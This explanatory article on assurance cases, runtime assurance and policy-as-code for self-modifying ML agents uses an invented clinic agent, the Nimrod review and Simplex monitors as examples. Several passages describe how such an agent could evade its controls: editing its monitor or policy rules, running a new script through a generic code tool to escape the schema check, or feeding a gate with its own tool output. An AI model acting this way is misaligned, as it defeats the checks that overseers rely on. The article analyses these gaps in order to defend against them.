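# Policy-as-code, runtime assurance and assurance cases for machine-learning systems

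## What the three methods are and what they take to be fixed

Assurance cases, runtime assurance and policy-as-code are three engineering methods for giving people grounds to trust software that could do harm. They developed separately, assurance cases in defence and other hazardous industries, runtime assurance in flight control and similar machinery, and policy-as-code in cloud computing operations. Engineers now apply all three to machine-learning systems, including *agents*, which are language models that act in a loop by calling tools (such as a database query or a payment) and reading the results. Some agents can also rewrite parts of themselves, such as their standing instructions or stored notes. The three methods were developed for systems that only people change, and it is not obvious how much of the assurance they are meant to provide still holds when the system makes some of the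 changes itself.

### An argument, an override and a verdict

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), describes the setting as "a defined application in a defined environment", so a case for an aircraft in one role does not automatically support the same aircraft in another. The standard covers a diagram notation that engineers use to draw such arguments, and it defines an argument as a connected series of claims. The overall claim rests on narrower ones, which may need support of their own, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as a test report or a hazard analysis. The glossary entry *assurance case* from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces an international definition that also requires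 explicit assumptions.

An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a *safety case*. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, describes how an AI company might use one. A writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker sees it only once the red team approves. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct case for the most capable models. The method produces an argument for a person to accept or reject, and doesn't stop anything by itself.

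In *runtime assurance*, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller while the system runs and replaces the controller's command when safety is at risk. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), opens with this incident, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. The controller could also be a neural network, because the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller works inside.

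In Hobbs and colleagues' notation, the mechanism takes the current state of the system, $x$, and the controller's desired input, $u_{\rm des}$, and returns the input that the machine actually receives, $u_{\rm act}$. It must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep $u_{\rm act}$ as close to $u_{\rm des}$ as it can. They distinguish the constraint set (the states that break no rule now) from the smaller safe set (the states from which the available controls can keep the system within the rules for all future time). A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act before the system leaves the safe set. The system's *fallback* is what it does after a rejected command. In the F-16 this is a recovery manoeuvre,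 and in the Simplex architecture a verified backup controller takes over.

The proof of safety covers the monitor and the fallback but not the controller, so engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. This is attractive for a system that changes itself. However, the proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is void if the real machine differs much from the model.

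*Policy-as-code* means writing rules about permitted actions in a machine-readable language, keeping them under version control, and having a program, the *policy engine*, evaluate them. *Policy as Code (PaC)*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), contrasts this with the older practice of keeping policies in prose documents and having reviewers check software against them by hand. A typical rule forbids running a container (a packaged program) with superuser permissions. According to the documentation of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, software sends the engine a structured description of its request. The engine evaluates the description against the rules and returns a decision, which the requesting software must carry out. A policy can refuse requests by default, allowing only those that a rule permits.

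For an agent, the request is a tool call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its prompt and memory, routes its tool calls and enforces limits. The paper treats the decision on each call as a function of the tools, the call's arguments, the state of the run and the policy in force. The function returns one of three verdicts on that call: allow, deny or prompt. Prompt means that the harness asks for confirmation first. A deterministic engine always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, even when that verdict is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) presents a rule-based system of this sort and acknowledges that its rules are an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete.

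Runtime assurance and policy-as-code both work at the *action boundary*, the last point where a proposed action can be stopped before it takes effect. After rejecting an action, a runtime-assurance mechanism substitutes a prepared safe command, whereas a policy engine returns a refusal without specifying what the agent should do instead. An assurance case can cite either method as evidence.

### The parts of an agent and who can change them

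*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines an agent system as $\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$, where $\psi$ is the underlying language model, $C$ its context, $W$ the tools it can call and $\Gamma$ the architecture, meaning the order in which things run. The context consists of a prompt and a memory, so the four parts of an agent that matter for assurance are its model weights, prompt, memory and tools. The harness connects these parts and contains the control flow $\Gamma$.

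| Part | What it is | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training sets | The developer, by training a new version; a deployer who holds a copy; the agent, only if it can start a training run |
| Prompt | Standing instructions in plain text | The deployer; the agent, if the harness keeps the prompt where the agent can write |
| Memory | Notes and records that carry over between sessions | The agent, in ordinary use; indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads and notes down |
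| Tools | Functions the model can call, each with a description | The deployer; an outside supplier who maintains a tool; the agent, if it can write and register code |

The deployer can also change the harness, and so can an agent with write access to the harness's files. A *frozen model* is one whose weights do not change after release. An agent built on a frozen model can still behave differently in March from how it behaved in January, because only the weights, one row of the table, are fixed.

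Gao and colleagues define self-evolution as a function, $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$, that takes the current agent $\Pi$, the record $\tau$ of what it did and the feedback $r$ it received, and returns a changed agent $\Pi'$. They count an update only if its effect persists. Answering one question in French because a user asked for it does not count, but writing "this user wants French" to memory does, because it changes what the agent will do later. Their definition also requires that the change aim at better performance, which is too narrow for safety purposes because a bad note alters behaviour whatever its purpose was. The broader term *self-modification* covers any lasting change that an agent makes to its own prompt, memory, tools or workflow, whether or not its weights change. Experiments have already measured harm from self-modification.

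### An invented example: the clinic agent

Suppose a small clinic runs an agent on a frozen model from an outside company. The agent reads patient records and writes medication orders. It keeps its own notes, such as which doctor prefers once-daily dosing, and it can write small tools, such as a script that calculates a child's dose from body weight. The example is invented, but its setting is realistic enough. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested machine-readable rules on logs of agents working in a medical-records benchmark. One of those rules requires an allergy check before any medication order.

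An assurance case for the clinic agent would be an argument, based on tests and a hazard analysis, that this model with this prompt and these tools does not issue dangerous orders in this clinic. The clinic's managers would read it before switching the agent on. Runtime assurance would put a monitor between the agent and the pharmacy. The monitor would track each patient's running dose and replace any order that would push the dose toward a toxic level with a fallback, perhaps holding the order and paging a doctor. Policy-as-code would refuse any order for a patient with no allergy check on file, whatever explanation the model gave.

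### What has to stay fixed

Each of those descriptions takes certain things for granted. With an aircraft or a server configuration they mostly hold, and engineers have had little reason to dwell on them. Five matter here:

1. The thing people assessed is the thing that is running.
2. People know in advance which actions the system can take.
3. The monitor and its rules lie outside the system's reach.
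4. Evidence stays valid until people change something.
5. People can review changes as fast as they occur.

Safety engineers have long known that an assessment is tied to a particular version of a system. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, calls for evidence that the safety requirements correspond to the system "as designed and implemented", and elsewhere ASEMS describes a safety case report as a snapshot that gives limited assurance at the time of publication. A report on a ship or a radar goes out of date slowly. The clinic agent starts taking notes on its first morning, so by Friday it has the same weights as when the managers approved it but a different memory. How much this matters depends on how the claim is worded, because the change may invalidate a finding about which orders the agent writes but does not affect a finding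 about what the weights can do.

Physical actions are easy to list in advance. Hobbs and colleagues take the set of admissible inputs from the limits of the machine's actuators, which engineers can measure before the first flight. Mondl and colleagues instead use a schema, a typed list of possible requests that a program generates from the tool definitions. The schema also helps to catch faulty rules written in the policy language Cedar. If the clinic agent writes a new tool, the schema is out of date. Refusing by default would then block the tool, which is safe but defeats the point of letting the agent write tools. It would be worse if the agent ran its new script through a general "run code" tool that the schema already lists, because the engine would check only the familiar tool name and not the new script. Mondl and colleagues also note that their engine can deny tool calls but cannot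 control dialogue, so if a clinic agent tells a nurse the wrong dose, there is no request for the engine to refuse.

An agent that reads files and runs code may well be able to edit the monitor that watches it, which an autopilot cannot do. It therefore matters which components belong to the *trusted base*, meaning those that must work correctly and stay out of the agent's reach for a guarantee to hold. Mondl and colleagues keep their rules outside the context window (the text that the model reads), so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot change how the policy engine applies them, and the harness blocks the action if the engine fails. An agent with write access to the policy folder could still change the rules, and preventing that requires a separate safeguard.

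The facts that the rules depend on also need protection. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from real tool results and from what users say, never from the model's own claims, so an agent cannot satisfy the allergy rule by saying that it has checked. But if the clinic agent wrote the allergy-lookup tool itself, the tool's output would still arrive as a tool result, and the gate would be relying indirectly on the agent's own word.

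*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, says that traditional assurance cases establish confidence at design time and should not need frequent updates. On that view, having to revise the argument after the system enters service suggests that the argument was invalid from the start. *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* takes change more seriously, pointing out that evidence may reflect "old development artefacts or old assumptions".

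Because the claims in a case are linked, repairing it is also laborious. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a ripple effect, in which one change to a case forces many others. It also quotes a British defence standard that requires developers to examine every amendment to a system's deployment against the assumptions in its case. Under ASEMS's *In-Service Safety Management System*, projects should likewise keep the assurance matched to current design and use.

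All of this advice assumes that a change has an author and a date, and that somebody has the job of checking what it invalidates. When the clinic agent writes itself a note, nobody has that job unless the clinic creates it, for instance with an *admission gate*, an external check on whether a change the agent proposes may persist.

The pace of change is also a problem. CNCF argues for policy-as-code because manual checks cannot keep up with cloud software. Policy-as-code moves human attention from individual deployments to the rules, which are kept in version control so that people can see who changed what and undo changes. This works while the rules, and the systems they describe, change more slowly than people can read. If the clinic agent sees 40 patients a day and writes one note on each, it makes 10,000 changes to itself in a year of 250 working days, and no clinic will reopen its safety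 argument that often. Runtime assurance avoids much of this burden because its proof does not depend on the controller. The proof still holds when the agent writes notes, since they change only what the agent asks for. It does not cover the dosing script if that script can act on the world directly, because such a script is more like a new actuator than a new controller, and the monitor's model of the machine does not include it.

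## Assurance cases for fixed designs and frozen models

Assurance cases came into use after a series of industrial disasters in Britain. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, writes that the safety standards of the time were often prescriptive codes, and that a company claimed its plant was safe by showing that it had met the regulator's requirements. In his account, the industries lacked a systematic examination of safety and a way to communicate the result to a regulator.

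Under the offshore safety-case regimes of Britain and Australia, the operator decides what to argue and the regulator then challenges the argument. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British regime as a regulator, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) that rule-writers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. Prescriptive rules remained alongside safety cases because Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended using both.

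The burden of proof lies with the developer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that a system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. They add that the argument must concern outcomes, so showing that engineers followed good practice or met a design standard is not enough.

### A small case for the clinic agent

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, and a *strategy* explains how narrower goals support a broader one. *Context* specifies what the terms in a claim refer to, and a *solution* is a reference to evidence. In Kelly's six-step method for building the tree, the writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, sets out the assumptions behind it, and writes the narrower claims it calls for. The writer repeats these five steps until every claim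 is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, then cites that evidence in the sixth step.

Hawkins works through the example of an insulin infusion pump. His top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and he defines each part of the claim by reference to a document. The design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines "adequately safe" as having reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. He then argues the claim one hazard at a time, covering low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

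The same steps give a small tree for the clinic agent:

- Goal: the agent's medication orders are adequately safe for routine use in this clinic.
  - Context: "the agent" means the model version, prompt, notes and tools that the managers approved on 1 March. "Routine use" means outpatient orders written while a doctor is on duty. "Adequately safe" means that the clinic has reduced every hazard in its hazard log as low as reasonably practicable.
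  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in the log, assuming that the patient records are accurate.
    - Goal: the risk of an allergic reaction is acceptably low. Solution: tests of the policy engine that refuses any order with no allergy check on file.
    - Goal: the risk of an overdose is acceptably low. Solution: the safety proof for the monitor that tracks each patient's running dose.
    - Goal: the risk of the wrong drug for the patient's condition is acceptably low. Solution: 300 simulated consultations in which the agent wrote no dangerous order.

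The context entries determine what a later change can break. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that in many existing cases the context is assumed knowledge and the assumptions are implicit, so engineers have to piece them together when something changes. In the clinic's tree, the context entries explicitly limit the top claim to the notes the agent had on 1 March.

### Doubts that could defeat a claim

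A tree like this shows only the reasons for believing the claim. A good case also records the reasons for doubting it, which assurance engineers call *defeaters*. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to an argument. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log from another clinic in which the same agent ordered a double dose and the monitor let it through. An undercutting challenge shows that the support offered for a claim does not establish it, but leaves open whether the claim is true. The clinic's allergy branch is open to an undercutting challenge because the tests show only that an allergy check was on file, not that the agent heeded the result. SCSC added symbols for such challenges to the notation in 2021.

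A challenge may turn out to be wrong, in which case the developer rebuts it and keeps a record of the exchange. Otherwise Hawkins lists four responses:

- change the system or the argument
- add an argument for trusting the disputed evidence
- add an argument about how people will operate the system
- monitor the system in service for signs that the challenge is true

In his example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. The hazard log did not include this, so he adds it to the log and adds a new goal to the tree.

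Another of his challenges, that a user might modify the pump, matters more for agents. The modified pump would no longer match its design document, so the assurance case would describe a different device. The pump's developers quickly answer this by citing tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. The clinic cannot give this answer, because its agent modifies itself by design whenever it writes a note.

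The clinic could reword the context so that "the agent" means this model and prompt with any set of notes. The overdose and allergy branches might still hold, since neither the dose monitor nor the allergy rule depends on the notes. The branch that rests on 300 consultations would not, because those consultations tested the agent with particular notes. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) calls an argument compelling only if the people making it have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. For the reworded claim, they would have to consider every note that the agent might write.

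### The Nimrod and the case against arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, and design decisions made decades earlier had created the danger.

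The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry's report that the London Review of Books quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (2009). Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part. The case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

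The people who wrote and approved the safety case mostly believed the Nimrod was safe before they began. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the inquiry's finding of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Haddon-Cave describes fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. He also describes much heavier use of the ageing fleet from the late 1990s, so the Nimrods flying in 2006 were older and more heavily used than they had been for most of those 30 years.

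Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. He extended the warning to GSN, in which the top goal is the conclusion the writer hopes to reach, and said he had seen diagrams yards long whose complexity gave false comfort.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is at fault. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Confirmation bias leads someone who sets out to prove safety to notice the evidence that supports it and interpret the rest to fit. She would therefore stop certifying systems on the basis of an argument for safety. She favours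 STPA, a hazard analysis in which engineers model how a system is controlled and then search for ways the control could fail. By her account, STPA found so many routes to an accidental launch in a missile-defence system that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component worked as intended. The example shows that a deliberate search for failure can find a great deal, but it is her own report of her own method, and she compares STPA with older hazard analyses, not with a safety case.

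Leveson also claims that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, instead called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He advised the Ministry of Defence to keep them, rename them "risk cases" and have the armed services write them with help from front-line crews. His inquiry concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. One badly made case cannot settle whether good ones work, but it does show that a bad case can go through years of work and a formal sign-off without anyone stopping it, which is roughly what Leveson would predict.

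Leveson's critics concede part of this. Wilkinson, who is defending a system he helped to build, accepts the point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases so hard. He objects more strongly to the claim in Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because she gives no source. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards, but mixed views on whether they had improved safety culture. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), also treat confirmation bias as a credible worry, but reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases after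 the design is finished.

Neither side can support its position with accident statistics, because disasters are rare and have many causes, and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Chris Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write.

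Hawkins's own answer is to have the developer stop after each level of the tree and look for ways that level could be wrong before adding the next. Independent reviewers repeat the exercise later. Hawkins has illustrated the method on the simplified pump but has not yet validated it on a full project. The independent review probably matters more than the developer's own checks, because the developer's bias is the problem.

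### Fitting the method to trained models

A design document explains how a pump works, but a neural network's training data, training code and test results don't explain, in terms an engineer can inspect, why the network gives a particular output. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building a safety case from these materials. At the end of each stage, engineers produce part of the argument by filling in a ready-made GSN pattern.

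1. *Scoping.* Engineers take the hazard analysis of the whole system and decide what the learned component must do to keep the risk down. For a self-driving car this might be to identify, from 50 metres away, the pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct positions. The requirement doesn't mention machine learning, and it can be less strict if another component provides a backup.
2. *Safety requirements.* Engineers translate that into something they can measure on the model. In the crossing example, every box that the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
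3. *Data management.* Engineers specify what the data must cover, collect it and check it against the specification. They keep the data for the final verification apart from the data that they use to build the model.
4. *Model learning.* Engineers train candidate models and test them internally, recording the choices they make.
5. *Model verification.* Engineers check the chosen model against the requirements from the second stage, using the data they had set aside.
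6. *Model deployment.* Engineers install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

The process is iterative. If verification shows that the model misses pedestrians in some conditions, engineers may have to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement. Even a single component requires considerable documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

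AMLAS begins with the whole system because a model's errors matter only through their effect on the system's behaviour. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines two trained networks that use camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. Tested alone, one network had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made substantial errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in simulated taxi runs because the steering controller tolerated the errors. He and Schumann also found that a manually generated set of training runs did not cover an aircraft entering the runway partway along.

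The component's case still depends on the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS explicitly assumes that engineers derived the right requirements from the hazard analysis, and leaves this assumption to be justified in the system's safety case. Leveson similarly argues in her slides that nobody can certify software as safe apart from the system it belongs to.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and training ends before release. The clinic agent fits this badly. An outside company trained its language model on data the clinic has never seen, so the clinic cannot itself produce the evidence for the data and learning stages. The clinic can verify the agent's orders and test the agent in place, but only as the agent is on the day of the test, and no AMLAS stage covers the notes it will write in April.

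UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies the assurance case to a whole automated vehicle that drives without human supervision. The manufacturer must write a safety case, and an independent assessor must check it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the manufacturer to consider, including some related to machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. These lists give some protection against confirmation bias, because the manufacturer has to respond to doubts other people thought of. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a required number of test miles, so the manufacturer must argue for its own criteria.

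UL 4600 also provides for a case that is found to be wrong after release. Manufacturers define *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, if the case claims the vehicle detects at least a certain share of pedestrians in rain, the manufacturer measures that share on the road. A result below the threshold means the claim is false and the argument needs revision. Other engineers have taken this further, with cases that people or programs update during operation.

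### What a clean test record proves

One branch of the clinic's tree rests on 300 simulated consultations without a dangerous order. Suppose that every consultation has the same probability $p$ of producing a dangerous order and that the outcomes are independent. The probability of 300 clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^{300}$. If $p$ were 1%, this would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass the whole series less than once in twenty attempts. In statistical terms, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For $n$ clean runs the bound is

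$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$. The 95% describes how seldom the test would pass a system at or above the bound. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below 1%, which would require some prior estimate of how good such agents are.

A 1% bound is not reassuring for medication orders. If the clinic's agent writes 40 orders a day for 250 days, a 1% failure rate means 100 dangerous orders a year. A single failure among the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing can also take a long time. He and Schumann's simulated taxi runs take about three minutes each, so 300 would occupy one simulator for 15 hours and 30,000 for about two months.

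The calculation also needs conditions that testers can easily break. Running the agent 30 times on each of ten patient records gives 300 runs, but far fewer than 300 independent ones. If the test patients are simpler than real patients, the bound applies only to simple patients. The system must also stay the same throughout testing, which is a problem for an agent with a memory. If the agent keeps its notes between runs, earlier runs influence later ones, and the 200th run tests a different agent from the first. If the testers wipe the notes before every run, the runs are comparable, but the bound then describes an agent with empty notes, which the clinic has only at the start of deployment.

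After a change, the old runs give no bound for the new version unless someone can argue that the change doesn't affect the failure in question. Testing each version afresh is hardly practical. If an agent writes 10,000 notes a year and each note creates a new version, keeping a 1% bound on every version would take three million consultations a year. Relying on the Nimrod's 30 years of flying was a mistake for the same reason, since the aircraft's age and workload had changed during that time.

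### How regulators treat systems that change

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, says civil certification assumes that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. A neural network that keeps learning in flight has no obvious way to meet that condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore separates *learned* AI from *learning* AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Learned AI stops changing when its training ends, so developers can assess each version before release. Learning AI keeps changing in service, and the FAA treats its assurance as a different problem.

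The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets nearly the same limit. The 2024 edition of its guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves learning in operation out of scope. The requirements would make little sense for a model that was still learning, because they depend on training having finished. For example, He and Schumann list objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance under which applicants should provide quantifiable guarantees of how well a model generalises beyond its training data, and evidence that the training process is reproducible.

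Medical device regulators can permit some changes without a new review each time. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and it assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the stated procedure. For instance, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, provided that accuracy on a fixed test set does not fall below a stated level. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

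Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Providers have not yet had to apply this rule, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

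The American plan and the European exemption both depend on someone describing a change before it happens. This looks feasible for some of the clinic agent's changes. A plan could permit notes about which doctors prefer once-daily dosing, forbid notes about dose limits, and specify a test that the agent must pass after each batch of notes. A program would have to sort the notes, since no staff member will read them all, and the plan would be only as reliable as that sorting. The tools that the agent writes for itself are harder to cover. The clinic allows the agent to write scripts to meet needs that nobody foresaw, so a plan written in advance can include little about what those scripts will do.

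## Runtime assurance for controllers that cannot be verified

Unlike a change control plan, runtime assurance can tolerate changes that nobody anticipated, provided they affect only the controller. The best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, dates from the 1990s. Its inventors wanted engineers to be able to replace control software in a running factory or radar without having to trust the new version first.

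### Simplex and the upgrade problem

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department found a way to raise yield and quality with a small change to the control software. The change worked on a pilot plant, but the technician who wrote the software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process. The line manager did not want the change, and the factory never adopted it.

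A common protection against computer failure is to run the same software on several machines and take the majority output, but this makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade one machine in three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system uses the faulty output. Sha and colleagues therefore let the redundant parts differ, as long as each meets the critical requirement. For example, an oxygen mask keeps passengers alive even though it is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin.

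In a Simplex system, an *advanced controller* runs the machine in normal operation, although nobody has proved it safe. Engineers have verified that a much simpler *safe controller* can keep the machine out of danger if it takes over in any of a known set of states, the *recoverable region*. A decision module switches control to the safe controller whenever the advanced controller's next command could take the machine out of that region. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of the other.

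To replace a controller, the system runs the new one alongside the old on live data, monitoring its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the system switches from the old controller to the new one. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced on its end. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked, and they report that these changes could improve control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

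The advanced controller can change freely because the safe controller, the decision module, the model of the physical machine and some of the underlying computing system stay fixed. A new controller stuck in an endless loop could use up the processor time that the safe controller needs, so Simplex can give the safe controller higher priority. The safe controller's module also handles the advanced controller's outside communications, because a faulty controller could otherwise bypass it. The trusted base includes these priority and communication mechanisms as well as the fixed components.

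### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.5 seconds. Stopping from speed $v$ at a deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, so the vehicle would need $100/10 = 10$ m if it braked at once. But a monitor that waited until the vehicle was within 10 m of the obstacle could brake too late, because the controller could accelerate for half a second between two checks.

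The monitor has to allow for the worst command lasting one full period. Half a second of acceleration carries the vehicle $10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 5.25$ m and raises its speed to 11 m/s. Stopping from 11 m/s then takes $121/10 = 12.1$ m. The safe controller must therefore take over when less than 17.35 m remains. For a decision period $T$ and maximum acceleration $a$, the threshold is

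$$d_{\rm switch}(v) = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

If at least 17.35 m remains, the advanced controller keeps control for another half second. By then the vehicle is going at most 11 m/s and has at least 12.1 m left, which is enough to stop. The monitor then repeats the calculation for the new speed, and at 11 m/s the threshold is 20.15 m. Every check ensures that the vehicle can still stop at the next one, so it never reaches the obstacle, regardless of how the advanced controller chooses its commands.

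This worst-case rule ignores the command the controller has proposed. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes several methods, one of which is a less cautious monitor that predicts the effect of that command. Holding 10 m/s for half a second uses 5 m, and braking then takes 10 m, so the monitor can permit the command at any distance of 15 m or more. The worst-case rule would override the same command at 16 m.

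If the machine's motion is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state that the machine might reach, a method called reachability analysis. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) apply this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor switches to the safe controller if the set of positions the car could reach over a short horizon overlaps an obstacle or the corresponding set for another car. They assume that the other car keeps a constant speed and direction over that horizon, so the guarantee depends partly on whether it does.

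### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

Simplex has a prepared response to danger, but many software monitors can only stop a program. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes what such a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches a single run step by step and ends it just before a step that would break a rule. It does not change the program's actions or predict future ones.

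The monitor sees only the steps taken so far, so it is justified in halting a run only if the next step would break the rule whatever happened afterwards. Every violation must also occur at a definite step, or the monitor would let a bad run continue forever. Rules that meet both conditions are *safety properties*, which say that some bad thing never happens, such as "the program never sends a message after reading this file".

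Promises that something will eventually happen, called *liveness properties*, do not meet these conditions. One example is a rule that the clinic agent eventually answers every doctor's question. A question still open after an hour could be answered a minute later, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it can declare a violation, and halting the agent would prevent the answer. Adding a deadline doesn't help much. "Answers within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because a violation is certain once ten minutes have passed without an answer, but the monitor can't prevent that violation by stopping the agent. So although Schneider's result shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, it cannot enforce all of them.

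Satisfying a safety property in this sense may not keep anyone safe. Halting an aircraft's software in flight could satisfy a rule against forbidden commands and still kill the passengers. Unlike Schneider's monitor, Simplex can replace a command, so it can guarantee that a vehicle will come to a stop. That guarantee depends on the proof about the safe controller. Overriding cannot make a poor advanced controller reach its destination.

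### Shields for reinforcement learning

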